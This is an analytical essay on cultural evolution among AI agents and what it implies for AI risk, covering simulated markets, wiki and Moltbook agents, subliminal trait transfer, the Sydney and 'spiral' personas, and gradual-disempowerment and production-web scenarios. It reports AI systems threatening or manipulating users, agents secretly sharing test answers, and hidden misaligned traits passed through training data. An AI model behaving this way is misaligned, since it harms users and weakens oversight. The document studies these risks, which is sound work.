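All three models in the donor game are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The experiment also does not establish whether selection caused the changes. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, which is selection. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In Price's terms, these differences are alteration, and Vallinder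 and Hughes could not rule out that alteration caused the trend. The agents also knew their goal and that the best half would survive, so they could work out for themselves which strategies might succeed.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) removed both difficulties. In the study, 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each question. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a model created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition, the program removed two randomly chosen agents each round and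 copied the prompts of others, also chosen at random.

| | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens per answer in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The rise without selection was not statistically significant. If it was real, the rewriting alone caused it, and the same tendency could explain about half the improvement under fines. Selection must then have overcome that tendency under token charges. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could have aimed for the result.

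Although nothing in the token market penalised correct answers, accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected this link. Other links between traits may be harder to foresee.

### Stories that change as they are retold

In a transmission chain, as in the game of telephone, each participant retells a text to the next. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, chains of people tend to preserve negative, social and stereotype-consistent information. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that ChatGPT showed many of the same biases, based on how much of the original story survived. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted what retellers added, and found that the emotional tone stayed stable. A reteller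 can therefore favour negative details without making the story more negative overall.

Changes are easier to see in longer chains. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) passed a story through 50 agents and found long periods without change, interrupted by bursts of rewriting. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts, and found that these properties moved towards attractors along the chains. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it varied with the model and its instructions.

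Each text in these chains has exactly one successor, so no version can spread by displacing others. Any consistent direction of change must come from alterations made at each step, which makes the chains a good illustration of the main rival to selection-based accounts of culture.

### Copying or reconstruction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others have developed a rival account, cultural attraction theory. On this view, people seldom copy a story or custom exactly. They rebuild it from what they notice and already know, and because human minds are similar, they tend to rebuild it in similar ways. A tradition can therefore stay stable even though each transmission is inaccurate. Jansson describes the theory as focusing on biased transformation rather than selection.

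A shared practice can emerge even when each person is only weakly inclined toward it. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which people learned an artificial language from the previous learner's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner was only slightly inclined to remove it. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite similar results for large groups, in which weak individual biases predicted the categories that people eventually shared.

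Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), and again with Peter Richerson in *Five Misunderstandings about Cultural Evolution* (2008). They accept that people reconstruct what they learn, but argue that if there are several strong attractors, reconstruction gathers variants into a few distinct forms, and even weak selection can then determine which form becomes common. They add that a population can preserve a variant despite individual errors, because learners can draw on many teachers or follow the majority.

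A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a story has a sad version and a happy one, and people prefer to pick up the sad one, with a content bias of B = 0.05. Each time someone passes on the sad version, there is a chance u that it turns into the happy one, and the reverse never happens. The sad version then settles at a share of

p = 1 − u/[(1 − u)B]

If u is 1 per cent, about 80 per cent of people end up with the sad version. If u is 10 per cent, the sad version dies out even though people prefer it. Selection therefore determines the outcome when retelling rarely turns one form into another, and attraction does when it often does so.

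Supporters of attraction theory could point to the telephone chains and the pull towards M in the naming game. Boyd and his colleagues could reply that agents in the naming game keep letters that match and drop those that don't, which is selection, and that the market for short answers overcame any pull from the rewriting. Both readings are partly right, but attraction should be unusually strong in these populations because all the agents usually run the same model and so share the same habits, while people's habits differ.

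### Agents on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis and used the wikis to share answers to a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines 1,201 of the usernames the agents chose and what each agent could see before it wrote.

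The agents copied pieces of usernames roughly in proportion to how often they saw them. If a fifth of recent usernames contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Of the 4,128 pieces in the usernames, only 256 were different. A simulation in which agents copied pieces from recent names at random, and invented a new piece 7 per cent of the time, closely matched how common each piece was. The fashions in names therefore look like random cultural drift.

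Wording also depended on the models' habits. If ρ is the share of form A on the page, the chance that an agent writes A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where μ_A and μ_B are the chances that it writes A or B whatever the page shows. These two terms act like the pull of an attractor. On average they add up to 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation. If each group of newcomers copied only the group before it, half of any departure from the models' default would disappear in about seven rounds for coined terms, and in two or three for the others. On the real wiki old text stayed visible, so planted forms would fade more slowly.

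Copying and attraction therefore operated in the same population, and their strengths differed between variants. De Marzo and colleagues warn that new procedures and claims would be the easiest to plant, because the models have no habits that resist them. However, their data show only what the agents could see, not what they read.

### Moltbook and its human operators

A much larger population gathered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traces most of this to people. About 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let people post as any agent.

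The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous. None of the six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Posting times are an imperfect measure of human involvement, and they did not match signs of it in the posts' content. However, after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, the agents that had posted irregularly returned first, as one would expect if people were directing them closely. Even agents that posted on schedule acted on personality files and the platform's suggestions about what to write.

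Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook developed norms. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents converged on the norms of their communities and enforced them, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports no robust sign that the society changed its members. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42 communities over 100 days, offers a way to reconcile these findings. The communities' vocabularies grew more distinct from one another, and posts within many specialised communities became more alike, but agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not grow more similar to one another.

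Newcomers already resembled the community they joined (an average similarity of 0.47, against 0.34 for a random alternative), and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks against 3.4). On this evidence, communities became distinct because of who joined and who stayed. Li, Han and colleagues call this sorting "attraction", but it is unrelated to Sperber's attractors. The researchers could not see the agents' instructions, and the people who wrote those instructions may have done much of the sorting.

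### Traits that pass through training data

An agent on the wiki forgot everything when its test ended. Training has more lasting effects, and developers often train one model on text that another has written. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this can pass on traits the text never mentions. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. A model trained on numbers written by a model that had been trained to behave badly also became more likely to give harmful answers.

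The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its internal settings slightly from that common starting point. The paper proves that if the student starts from the same point, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's settings away from the teacher's, whatever the subject of those outputs. A model with different settings processes the numbers differently and does not pick up the trait.

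As with prestige bias, irrelevant traits can spread along with useful ones. A developer might choose a teacher model because it writes good code and also pass on an unrelated trait. Checking the text would not reveal the trait, so the developer could not select against it that way.

### Which conditions for selection these systems meet

Vallinder and Hughes expect agents in general use to meet all three conditions for selection, because agents differ, learn from one another, and last longer if users and companies like their work. The populations studied so far meet them to different degrees:

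| | Variation | Inheritance | Consequences for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Names | Agents reuse names they have seen | Agents keep names that match |
| Donor game | Strategies | New agents read survivors' advice | Experimenters keep the richest half |
| Simulated market | Prompts | A model rewrites successful prompts | Experimenters set prices and remove bankrupt agents |
| Telephone chains | Different versions of a text | Each agent retells the last version | None, as each version has one successor |
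| Wiki | Names and wording | Strong copying | Little sign that better variants spread |
| Moltbook | Writing styles | Disputed | Agents that fit in stay slightly longer |
| Subliminal learning | Traits of teacher models | Strong within a model family | Depends on which models developers train on |

People designed the rewards in the laboratory populations that meet all three conditions. Outside the laboratory, the wiki agents copied readily but showed little selection, and Moltbook showed slight selection among agents but no clear evidence that they learned from one another. Companies could unintentionally supply the missing selection and copying if they keep the agents that earn the most and use their prompts or outputs to make the next ones.

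## Ideas and personas that spread through AI systems

If AI systems can pick up cultural variants from text and pass them on, some variants may eventually spread with little help from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would weaken two limits on how harmful a culture can become. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any AI seizing power. Its account of culture builds directly on Boyd and Richerson.

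### Two limits on harmful culture

Every cultural variant has so far needed human carriers, who had to remember it, find it worth repeating and live long enough to pass it on. Printing presses and video cameras changed how variants spread, but people still did the thinking. Competition between groups is a second limit on which variants survive, since a variant that badly damages a community tends to disappear when that community fails. Kulveit and colleagues call this protection imperfect, and the New Guinea figures suggest that it was always slow and weak.

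AI could weaken both limits by taking over the producing, choosing and passing on of culture. A fully anti-human ideology has been unlikely to last because it needed enough people to keep it going. If AI systems kept it going instead, harming people would do less to reduce its chances of lasting.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

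### What spreads and how fast

The paper claims that once AI systems create and filter culture, variants that these systems can easily understand and reproduce, or that benefit them, may gain an advantage. It also claims that AI could generate and test variants much faster than people do, even if human taste still determined which ones succeeded. That could lead to more addictive content and more extreme ideologies, and leave societies less time to learn to resist them.

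Faster copying makes a declining variant disappear sooner, but it can let an attractive one spread too quickly for slower processes to stop it. In an earlier example, a norm with a content bias of 0.01 rose from 50 to 73 per cent in a century, with one round of copying a year. With one round a week, the same rise takes less than two years. Clan extinction at the median New Guinea rate could reverse the spread under yearly copying if Fₛₜ, the share of variation that lies between groups, was above 0.6. Under weekly copying, Fₛₜ would have to be about 0.99. Faster copying could therefore remove most of the protection that group competition provides, even if every carrier were still human.

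### A pathogen that changes host

Jan Kulveit develops the claim about selection in an essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has fewer chances to spread, so selection tends to limit how deadly it becomes. But if a virus spreads mainly in one species and occasionally infects another, selection doesn't limit the harm it does to the second. Kulveit argues that AI systems could become the main hosts of some cultural variants, with people as occasional hosts.

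The essay's historical example is the Xhosa cattle-killing in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said spirits had told her that the dead would rise if the Xhosa killed their cattle and stopped growing food. About 85 per cent of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn, according to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987). They slaughtered some 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death. Kulveit gives the same figures for cattle and deaths, and concludes that nobody holds the belief today because it "died with the community that it destroyed."

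The history does not support that conclusion. *‘Soft’ Believers and ‘Hard’ Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) estimates that 80 per cent of the Xhosa were dead or homeless by the end. At least 40,000 had left their homes, so the population must have been roughly 100,000, and most believers probably survived. Believers gave up the prophecy because it kept failing. Nongqawuse set one date after another and blamed each disappointment on the minority who had refused to kill their cattle, until the last date passed in May 1857. South African History Online reports that even King Sarhili, who had ordered his chiefs to obey, renounced the prophecy.

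People had also judged the prophecy against their own circumstances. Lungsickness had already killed more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and Peires considers the disease a necessary cause of the movement. Owners who expected to lose their herds anyway had less reason to spare them. Chief Anta's people, whose herds the disease never reached, refused to take part. The neighbouring Mfengu, allies of the British Cape Colony, also refused, although many had lost nine-tenths of their cattle.

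Famine and colonial land seizures both broke up the community. Bradford and Qotole, in *A great debate*, describe how the colonial authorities under Governor George Grey took most of Xhosaland on the false grounds that the believers wanted war. Four decades earlier, a prophet named Nxele had told the Xhosa to kill all red cattle and destroy their corn. Related beliefs survived, and Peires traces a mixture of Xhosa and Christian prophecy that remained influential well into the twentieth century.

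The Xhosa case shows that visible failure can end a harmful belief while many of the people who held it are still alive. Whether it would do the same in AI systems depends on someone correcting them when a belief fails.

### Sydney

In early 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine sometimes called itself Sydney, told users it loved them, and threatened them. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) attribute this persona to an accidental combination of a long, strange system prompt and probably imperfect training. Microsoft suppressed the persona within weeks, but users and journalists had already published many of its conversations, which AI companies later collected as training data.

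Milička and Bednářová had 12 models write fables about animals with no system prompt, with the original Bing prompt, and with only the words "You are Sydney". Given only those three words, recent models sometimes repeated nearly identical phrases, as Bing's original Sydney persona had. The original repetition probably came from a technical setting that newer models do not share, so they may have learned the habit from Sydney's published text. But Milička and Bednářová give only one example and did not measure how common the repetition was, so it could also be the ordinary style of the model that wrote the passage.

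Kulveit and colleagues also report that a few lines of prompting were enough to produce Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that the persona is easiest to bring out in models that developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, and that this later training hides the persona without removing it.

Sydney therefore probably reached later models, but mainly as a character they can imitate on request, and they do not always comply. Given the original Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the requests for a fable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet replied that it was Claude, not Sydney, and then wrote the fable anyway.

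People took part at every step in spreading the Sydney persona. Users coaxed it out and posted the results, journalists wrote about it, and companies chose to train on the text. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes Sydney as a cultural strain spread by the AI training loop rather than by people. But the persona spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that AI systems favour variants of their own.

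### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. One recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. A Business Insider journalist then made a glue pizza and ate some, warning readers in capital letters not to try it. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that in June, people who asked Google how much glue to put on pizza got the same advice, now citing the Business Insider article but leaving out its warning.

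Kulveit's essay attributes this to the article entering training data, which is probably wrong. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, says that these summaries do not simply generate answers from training data. The summary also cited an article only weeks old, so it most likely found the article through search. Reporters at 9to5Google and Fortune could not reproduce the advice soon afterwards, apparently because Google had disabled it. There is no evidence that any later model learned the advice or that anyone other than the journalist followed it.

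Feedback between people and search engines is older than chatbots. In the 2000s, pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on so many websites that the page became Google's top result for the phrase. The pranksters did this on purpose, whereas the journalists who reported the glue advice made it easier to find without meaning to.

### Spiral personas

From about April 2025, many people who used OpenAI's GPT-4o model in ChatGPT came to believe they had awakened a conscious being. Its messages kept returning to spirals, recursion and its own awareness. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Users posted their personas' writings and shared "seeds", prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", files that describe a persona so it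 can continue on another model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30 per cent of cases led to projects of this kind, and that one user joked about being used as "copy and paste bots".

People copied the personas to other models through conversation, often at the chatbot's suggestion. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half of the attempts worked. This shows that a newer model could adopt such a persona when prompted, but not that it had learned one in training. Some users also published manifestos intended for the training data of future models, but Lopez does not show that any model learned from them.

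Some of the similarity between personas may not come from copying. Lopez thinks most users arrived at the main themes independently, and some were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own insights. This suggests that spirals were an attractor, a theme towards which GPT-4o tended to reshape certain conversations. Lopez's cases all come from people who chose to post, so they cannot show how common the personas were or how often they harmed anyone.

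The users meant to spread these texts. A reader of Lopez's post objected that calling the personas parasites ignores this intent, because people who believe a conscious being is in trouble have good reason to help it. Lopez replied that a parasite could also make its host happy to help. The two views are compatible, since users often got the belief, and with it the wish to help, from the persona's messages.

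If selection shapes these personas, how they spread should affect how harmful they become. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that personas in long private relationships will be fairly mild, because they depend on users staying well enough to keep talking. Personas that rely on public posts can do more harm, and those that spread through training data depend on a user only until the text is online. The essay predicted that distinct strains would appear by late 2026, and it treats continued uniformity as evidence against strong selection.

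### How much people would have to rely on AI

A rare small-family preference spreads when ar + (1 − a)t > 1. The same condition applies to ideas and personas if people take the place of parents and AI systems take the place of teachers. Here a is the share of learning that comes from people, and r and t are how often people and AI systems, respectively, pass the variant on compared with its rivals.

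Suppose a variant harms its carriers so much that r is 0.5, while t is 1.2 (invented figures). The left-hand side is then 1.2 − 0.7a, which exceeds 1 only if a is below about 0.29. The full equation also shows where the variant settles:

| Weight of people | Weight of AI systems | Growth per round while rare | Share where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | × 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 0.85 | 0% |
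| 0.3 | 0.7 | × 0.99 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | × 1.025 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | × 1.06 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | × 1.13 | 100% |

The variant is equally harmful in every row, but a fairly small drop in the share of learning that comes from people, from 30 to 20 per cent, takes it from extinction to a majority. Even a variant that no person ever passed on (r = 0) would spread if that share fell below about 17 per cent.

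But AI systems must also favour the variant. If they passed it on only as often as its rivals (t = 1), it would decline as long as people had any influence. Sydney, the glue advice and the spiral personas all depended heavily on people posting them, so none of them shows that people's influence has already fallen this low. The agents on the German wikis did copy from one another without people in between, but they mostly copied usernames and wording.

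### Indifferent or hostile

One reader of Kulveit's essay asked why a culture that did not need people would harm them instead of ignoring them. This is a good objection, because in the calculation, giving people less weight reduces the penalty for harming them but adds no reward for it. *Persona Parasitology* accepts that it is unclear whether personas spreading only between AI systems would become harmful to people, but notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. That is weak evidence, because the many animal diseases that never harm people attract little attention.

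Another reader objected that Kulveit's reasoning would wrongly predict disaster for the Xhosa today, since most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa carriers, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. However, the culture of the 1850s colonists did not depend on the Xhosa either, and the colonists took most of the Xhosa's land. They could do great harm without wanting the Xhosa dead. The colonists' case resembles the danger from an AI-carried culture more closely than the prophecy does, because the people who held the ideas were not the ones who suffered from them. An AI-carried culture that was indifferent to people could likewise be dangerous if it competed with them for land, energy or money.

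### What developers can do

Unlike the hosts of a virus, AI developers can choose what their models learn and retrain them if something goes wrong. In the example, removing a tenth of the copies that AI systems pass on would lower t to 1.08, and the variant would then spread only if the weight of people fell below about 0.14. Removing a fifth would lower t to 0.96 and stop the variant altogether. Lopez urges companies to take this approach by keeping spiral texts out of training data.

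Filters remove only what they can detect. Much of Sydney's original text survives in screenshots, which text filters may miss but newer models can read. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that a trait can pass between related models through lists of numbers. Anyone can also keep using a model whose weights are public, whatever its developer decides later. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that filters will favour personas that get past them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

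Developers also have to want to remove a persona. Spiral posts became less common after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, but users campaigned for the model's return and got it back within days. Many grieved for it as they would for a friend or partner. A company that depends on its users may find it hard to remove something they love, even if it is bad for them.

### How people would be harmed

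A reader of Kulveit's essay complained that writing on this subject seldom gives concrete examples. Kulveit replied that people might give their resources to AI systems as humanity's rightful successors, plug themselves into machines that provide constant pleasure, accept ever tighter limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm, or make sacrifices for an ideology that claims to have solved morality. The reader found these examples useful but doubted that they described a distinct crisis, since people are likely to use their resources badly even without AI misleading them.

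All of these examples involve persuading people, so people would still be carriers. The preference for small families also spread among people while reducing the number of descendants they left, without a change of host. Kulveit's examples therefore depend more on AI making harmful ideas more persuasive, or spreading them faster than people can learn from the results, and less on culture no longer needing people. The change of host matters more where AI systems act on an idea themselves, for example by directing money or energy towards it without asking anyone.

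### Memetic capture

Sahoo proposes policies against what the paper calls memetic capture (a "meme" is a cultural variant). AI systems gradually take over how communities produce, select, pass on and contest culture, until culture no longer serves people and they can't tell that it has stopped. AI systems could do this by making most of what people read and watch, deciding what reaches them, and replacing the friends, teachers and therapists they work out their values with.

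The claim that people would not notice fits slow value drift, in which later generations may endorse what earlier ones would have rejected, but it is too strong as a general rule. Lopez found that users often broke with their personas, most commonly after an overly blatant lie. Podcast speakers also seem to have dropped "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI.

Sahoo's first proposal is an index of human influence over culture, with four scores from 0 to 1:

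index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The first three scores measure how much culture people create, how much of its distribution they control, and how much of their social interaction is with other people. The fourth compares the diversity of AI-made culture with that of human culture. The weights w add up to 1. With equal weights and scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, the index is 0.675. A large enough fall in any score within a year would trigger a review.

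Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed seats for minority cultures, would set the weights and issue binding instructions to regulators. The resulting rules would require AI companions to disclose that they are AI, outside auditors to check how diverse the training data is, and developers to share revenue with human creators. An international body would coordinate the rules and could recommend pausing high-risk applications. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release.

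The index measures how much people do, not whether the result is good for them. Xhosaland in 1856 would have scored 1 for production, selection and participation, because no AI was involved. A separate weakness is that the diversity score would not fall if AI made human culture more uniform and AI-made culture became equally uniform. Sahoo recognises this and says regulators would then have to reset the minimum.

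Some of the proposals would still address the dangers the calculation shows. Protecting human creators and relationships would maintain people's influence on what spreads, and audits for specific harmful variants could reduce how often AI systems pass them on. Preserving differences between communities would also give people other ways of life to compare with their own, which they need to notice that something has gone wrong.

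The assemblies are harder to defend, because their members would form their views in the same culture they were judging. Sahoo also concedes that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that a community might freely choose more AI in its culture. Requiring advance approval is meant to let assemblies decide before an application changes what people want. That could work for new kinds of AI, but many people already have AI companions, and some of them would help choose the rules.

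## Firms selected by profit and the production web story

A market can select among firms' practices without anyone choosing the result, whereas assemblies and regulators choose deliberately. A firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, and its practices usually disappear with it, whatever its owners wanted. Economists developed this idea decades before anyone applied it to AI, and they still disagree about how well such selection works.

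### Survival without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the usual textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, because nobody can follow this as an instruction when the future is uncertain. A manager choosing between a safe plan and a riskier one with a higher average return cannot know which will earn more. But the market selects firms by their results rather than their plans, so firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, even if the profits came from luck.

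Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travellers can. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without anyone changing route.

A rise in wages can work the same way. Suppose half of an industry's machines are in firms that employ ten workers per machine, and half are in firms that employ six. Wages go up, and every owner truthfully says that this won't change how they staff their machines. The labour-heavy firms now have higher costs, so they shrink by 20 per cent while the others grow by 20 per cent. The industry average falls from 8 workers per machine to 7.6. In Price's terms, this change is due entirely to selection rather than alteration.

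Alchian argues that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones, so it only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. A firm can also last a long time through luck. If a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. We can't tell whether a century-old firm was good or lucky without knowing how many firms started.

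Alchian thought that businesspeople copy firms that seem successful rather than act at random, and that they sometimes improve on those firms by copying them badly. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's objections

In 1953 Milton Friedman used selection to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise expected returns. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they do this because firms that behave very differently are unlikely to stay in business for long. He compared firms to leaves, which grow as if they were seeking sunlight, and to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the mathematics. *A Tale of Two Classics* describes the firm as the only one of these examples that involves cultural evolution.

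Alchian's argument supports only a weaker claim. *Special Issue Introduction*, an essay on evolutionary theories of organisation, points out that Alchian expected selection to produce relatively good firms, while Friedman expected it to produce optimal ones. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists honour Alchian's article for reviving their approach, and mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation.

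The economist Sidney Winter challenged Friedman in an essay, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes it as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers, which are quite demanding. Selection needs behaviour that lasts, but Friedman had written that a firm's behaviour could come from habit, "random chance, or whatnot". A firm that sets a profitable price by chance this year may set a bad one next year, so its success does nothing to make good pricing more common.

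Profitable firms also have to grow for selection to spread their methods. If an owner spends the profits on a yacht instead of expanding, the firm takes no business from worse-run rivals. Some firm must already be using the better method, and conditions must stay the same long enough for it to pay off. Meanwhile, new firms keep bringing back bad methods.

The effect of new firms is easy to underestimate. Let x be the share of a market held by firms with a bad method. Each year these firms lose a fraction d of their size relative to the others, and new firms take over a fraction e of the market. If a share x₀ of the newcomers use the bad method, then

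x′ = (1 − e)(1 − d)x/(1 − dx) + ex₀

If d and e are both 5 per cent and half the newcomers use the bad method (invented figures), x, the share of the market using it, settles at about 30 per cent. The method persists at that level even though selection continues to act against it.

### Routines

In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) propose that firms inherit routines, such as regular ways of setting prices, training staff or checking quality. A routine is thus a cultural variant carried by a firm. Nelson and Winter argue that routines depend largely on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down. This makes routines persistent, as selection requires, but also hard for other firms to copy.

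Nelson and Winter compare routines to genes, but firms do not have offspring in the usual sense, and they search for better routines on purpose, often when they are doing badly. The theory therefore combines guided variation with selection by profit. It does not assume that an industry ever settles into its best state.

### How quickly bad routines disappear

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, though they should be about equally efficient if market selection were as strong as Friedman's argument needs. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson's review of the evidence, reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th with the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one. An individual plant keeps about 60 to 80 per cent of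 its lead or lag from one year to the next, so most of a typical gap closes within a decade, but the overall spread remains because other plants fall behind.

Some of this spread comes from management. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms, helping them record faults, maintain machines and track stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Many owners had not known about these practices or had doubted that they would pay. Consistent with Winter's point about growth, better-run competitors had not driven these firms out, partly because owners hesitated to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives could help run it.

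Nine years later, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). Although the practices the plants had adopted were clearly profitable, the plants had dropped about half of them, often after a manager left. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. The study covers one industry in one country, with limited competition from imports, and selection may well work faster elsewhere.

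A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose there are no newcomers and no imitation, and firms with the worse routine lose a fixed percentage of their size each year relative to the others. The better routine then takes this long to spread from a tenth of the market to nine-tenths:

| Ground lost each year by firms with the worse routine | Years needed |
|---|---|
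| 1% | 437 |
| 5% | 86 |
| 10% | 42 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 6 |

Markets can remove a disastrous routine within a few years, but a mediocre one may last as long as the industry does. Profit is also an imperfect measure of efficiency, because a badly run firm with few competitors can stay profitable for decades, and a firm can profit from a practice that harms its customers.

### The production web

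In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described several versions of a future in which competition between firms leads to human extinction, although nobody wants it and no single AI system takes over.

In the first, software companies sell a management assistant that analyses a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so they adopt it too. The most automated firms trade faster and begin to deal mainly with one another, in sectors such as materials, construction and robotics. Eventually these firms can supply everything they need themselves. Critch calls their network the production web.

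People benefit at first, because goods become very cheap and workers leave with generous retirement packages. But the firms' real objectives are encoded in large networks of parameters that nobody understands, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, resources that people need but machines don't.

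Critch then changes who does what:

| Version | What firms automate first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Firms bypass banks with digital currencies, and regulators lose track |
| 1b | Software engineering | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate too. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster |
| 1d | Deal-making, by software organisations that trade in a digital currency | Governments act slowly, because people are getting free homes and food |

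In version 1d, people lose the ability to stop the process in little more than a year. The other three versions take longer, but all four end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

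Critch attributes the robustness to a control loop, or feedback that corrects departures from the path. In the production web, the loop is competition, because firms, banks or countries that hold back fall behind those that do not. Making each AI system safe would not remove that pressure, so Critch also wants people to weaken it and find ways for firms and governments to cooperate. Such processes can also do good. Critch supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at controlling AI risks, since competition might help regulation keep pace with technology.

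Critch wrote all four versions on the same assumption about competition, so their shared ending is not evidence that reality would end the same way. One reader praised the post highly but doubted that assumption, arguing that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist changes they dislike. The evidence on productivity supports this objection. Indian textile firms went for years without keeping proper track of their stock, so many firms could presumably go for years without an automated chief executive.

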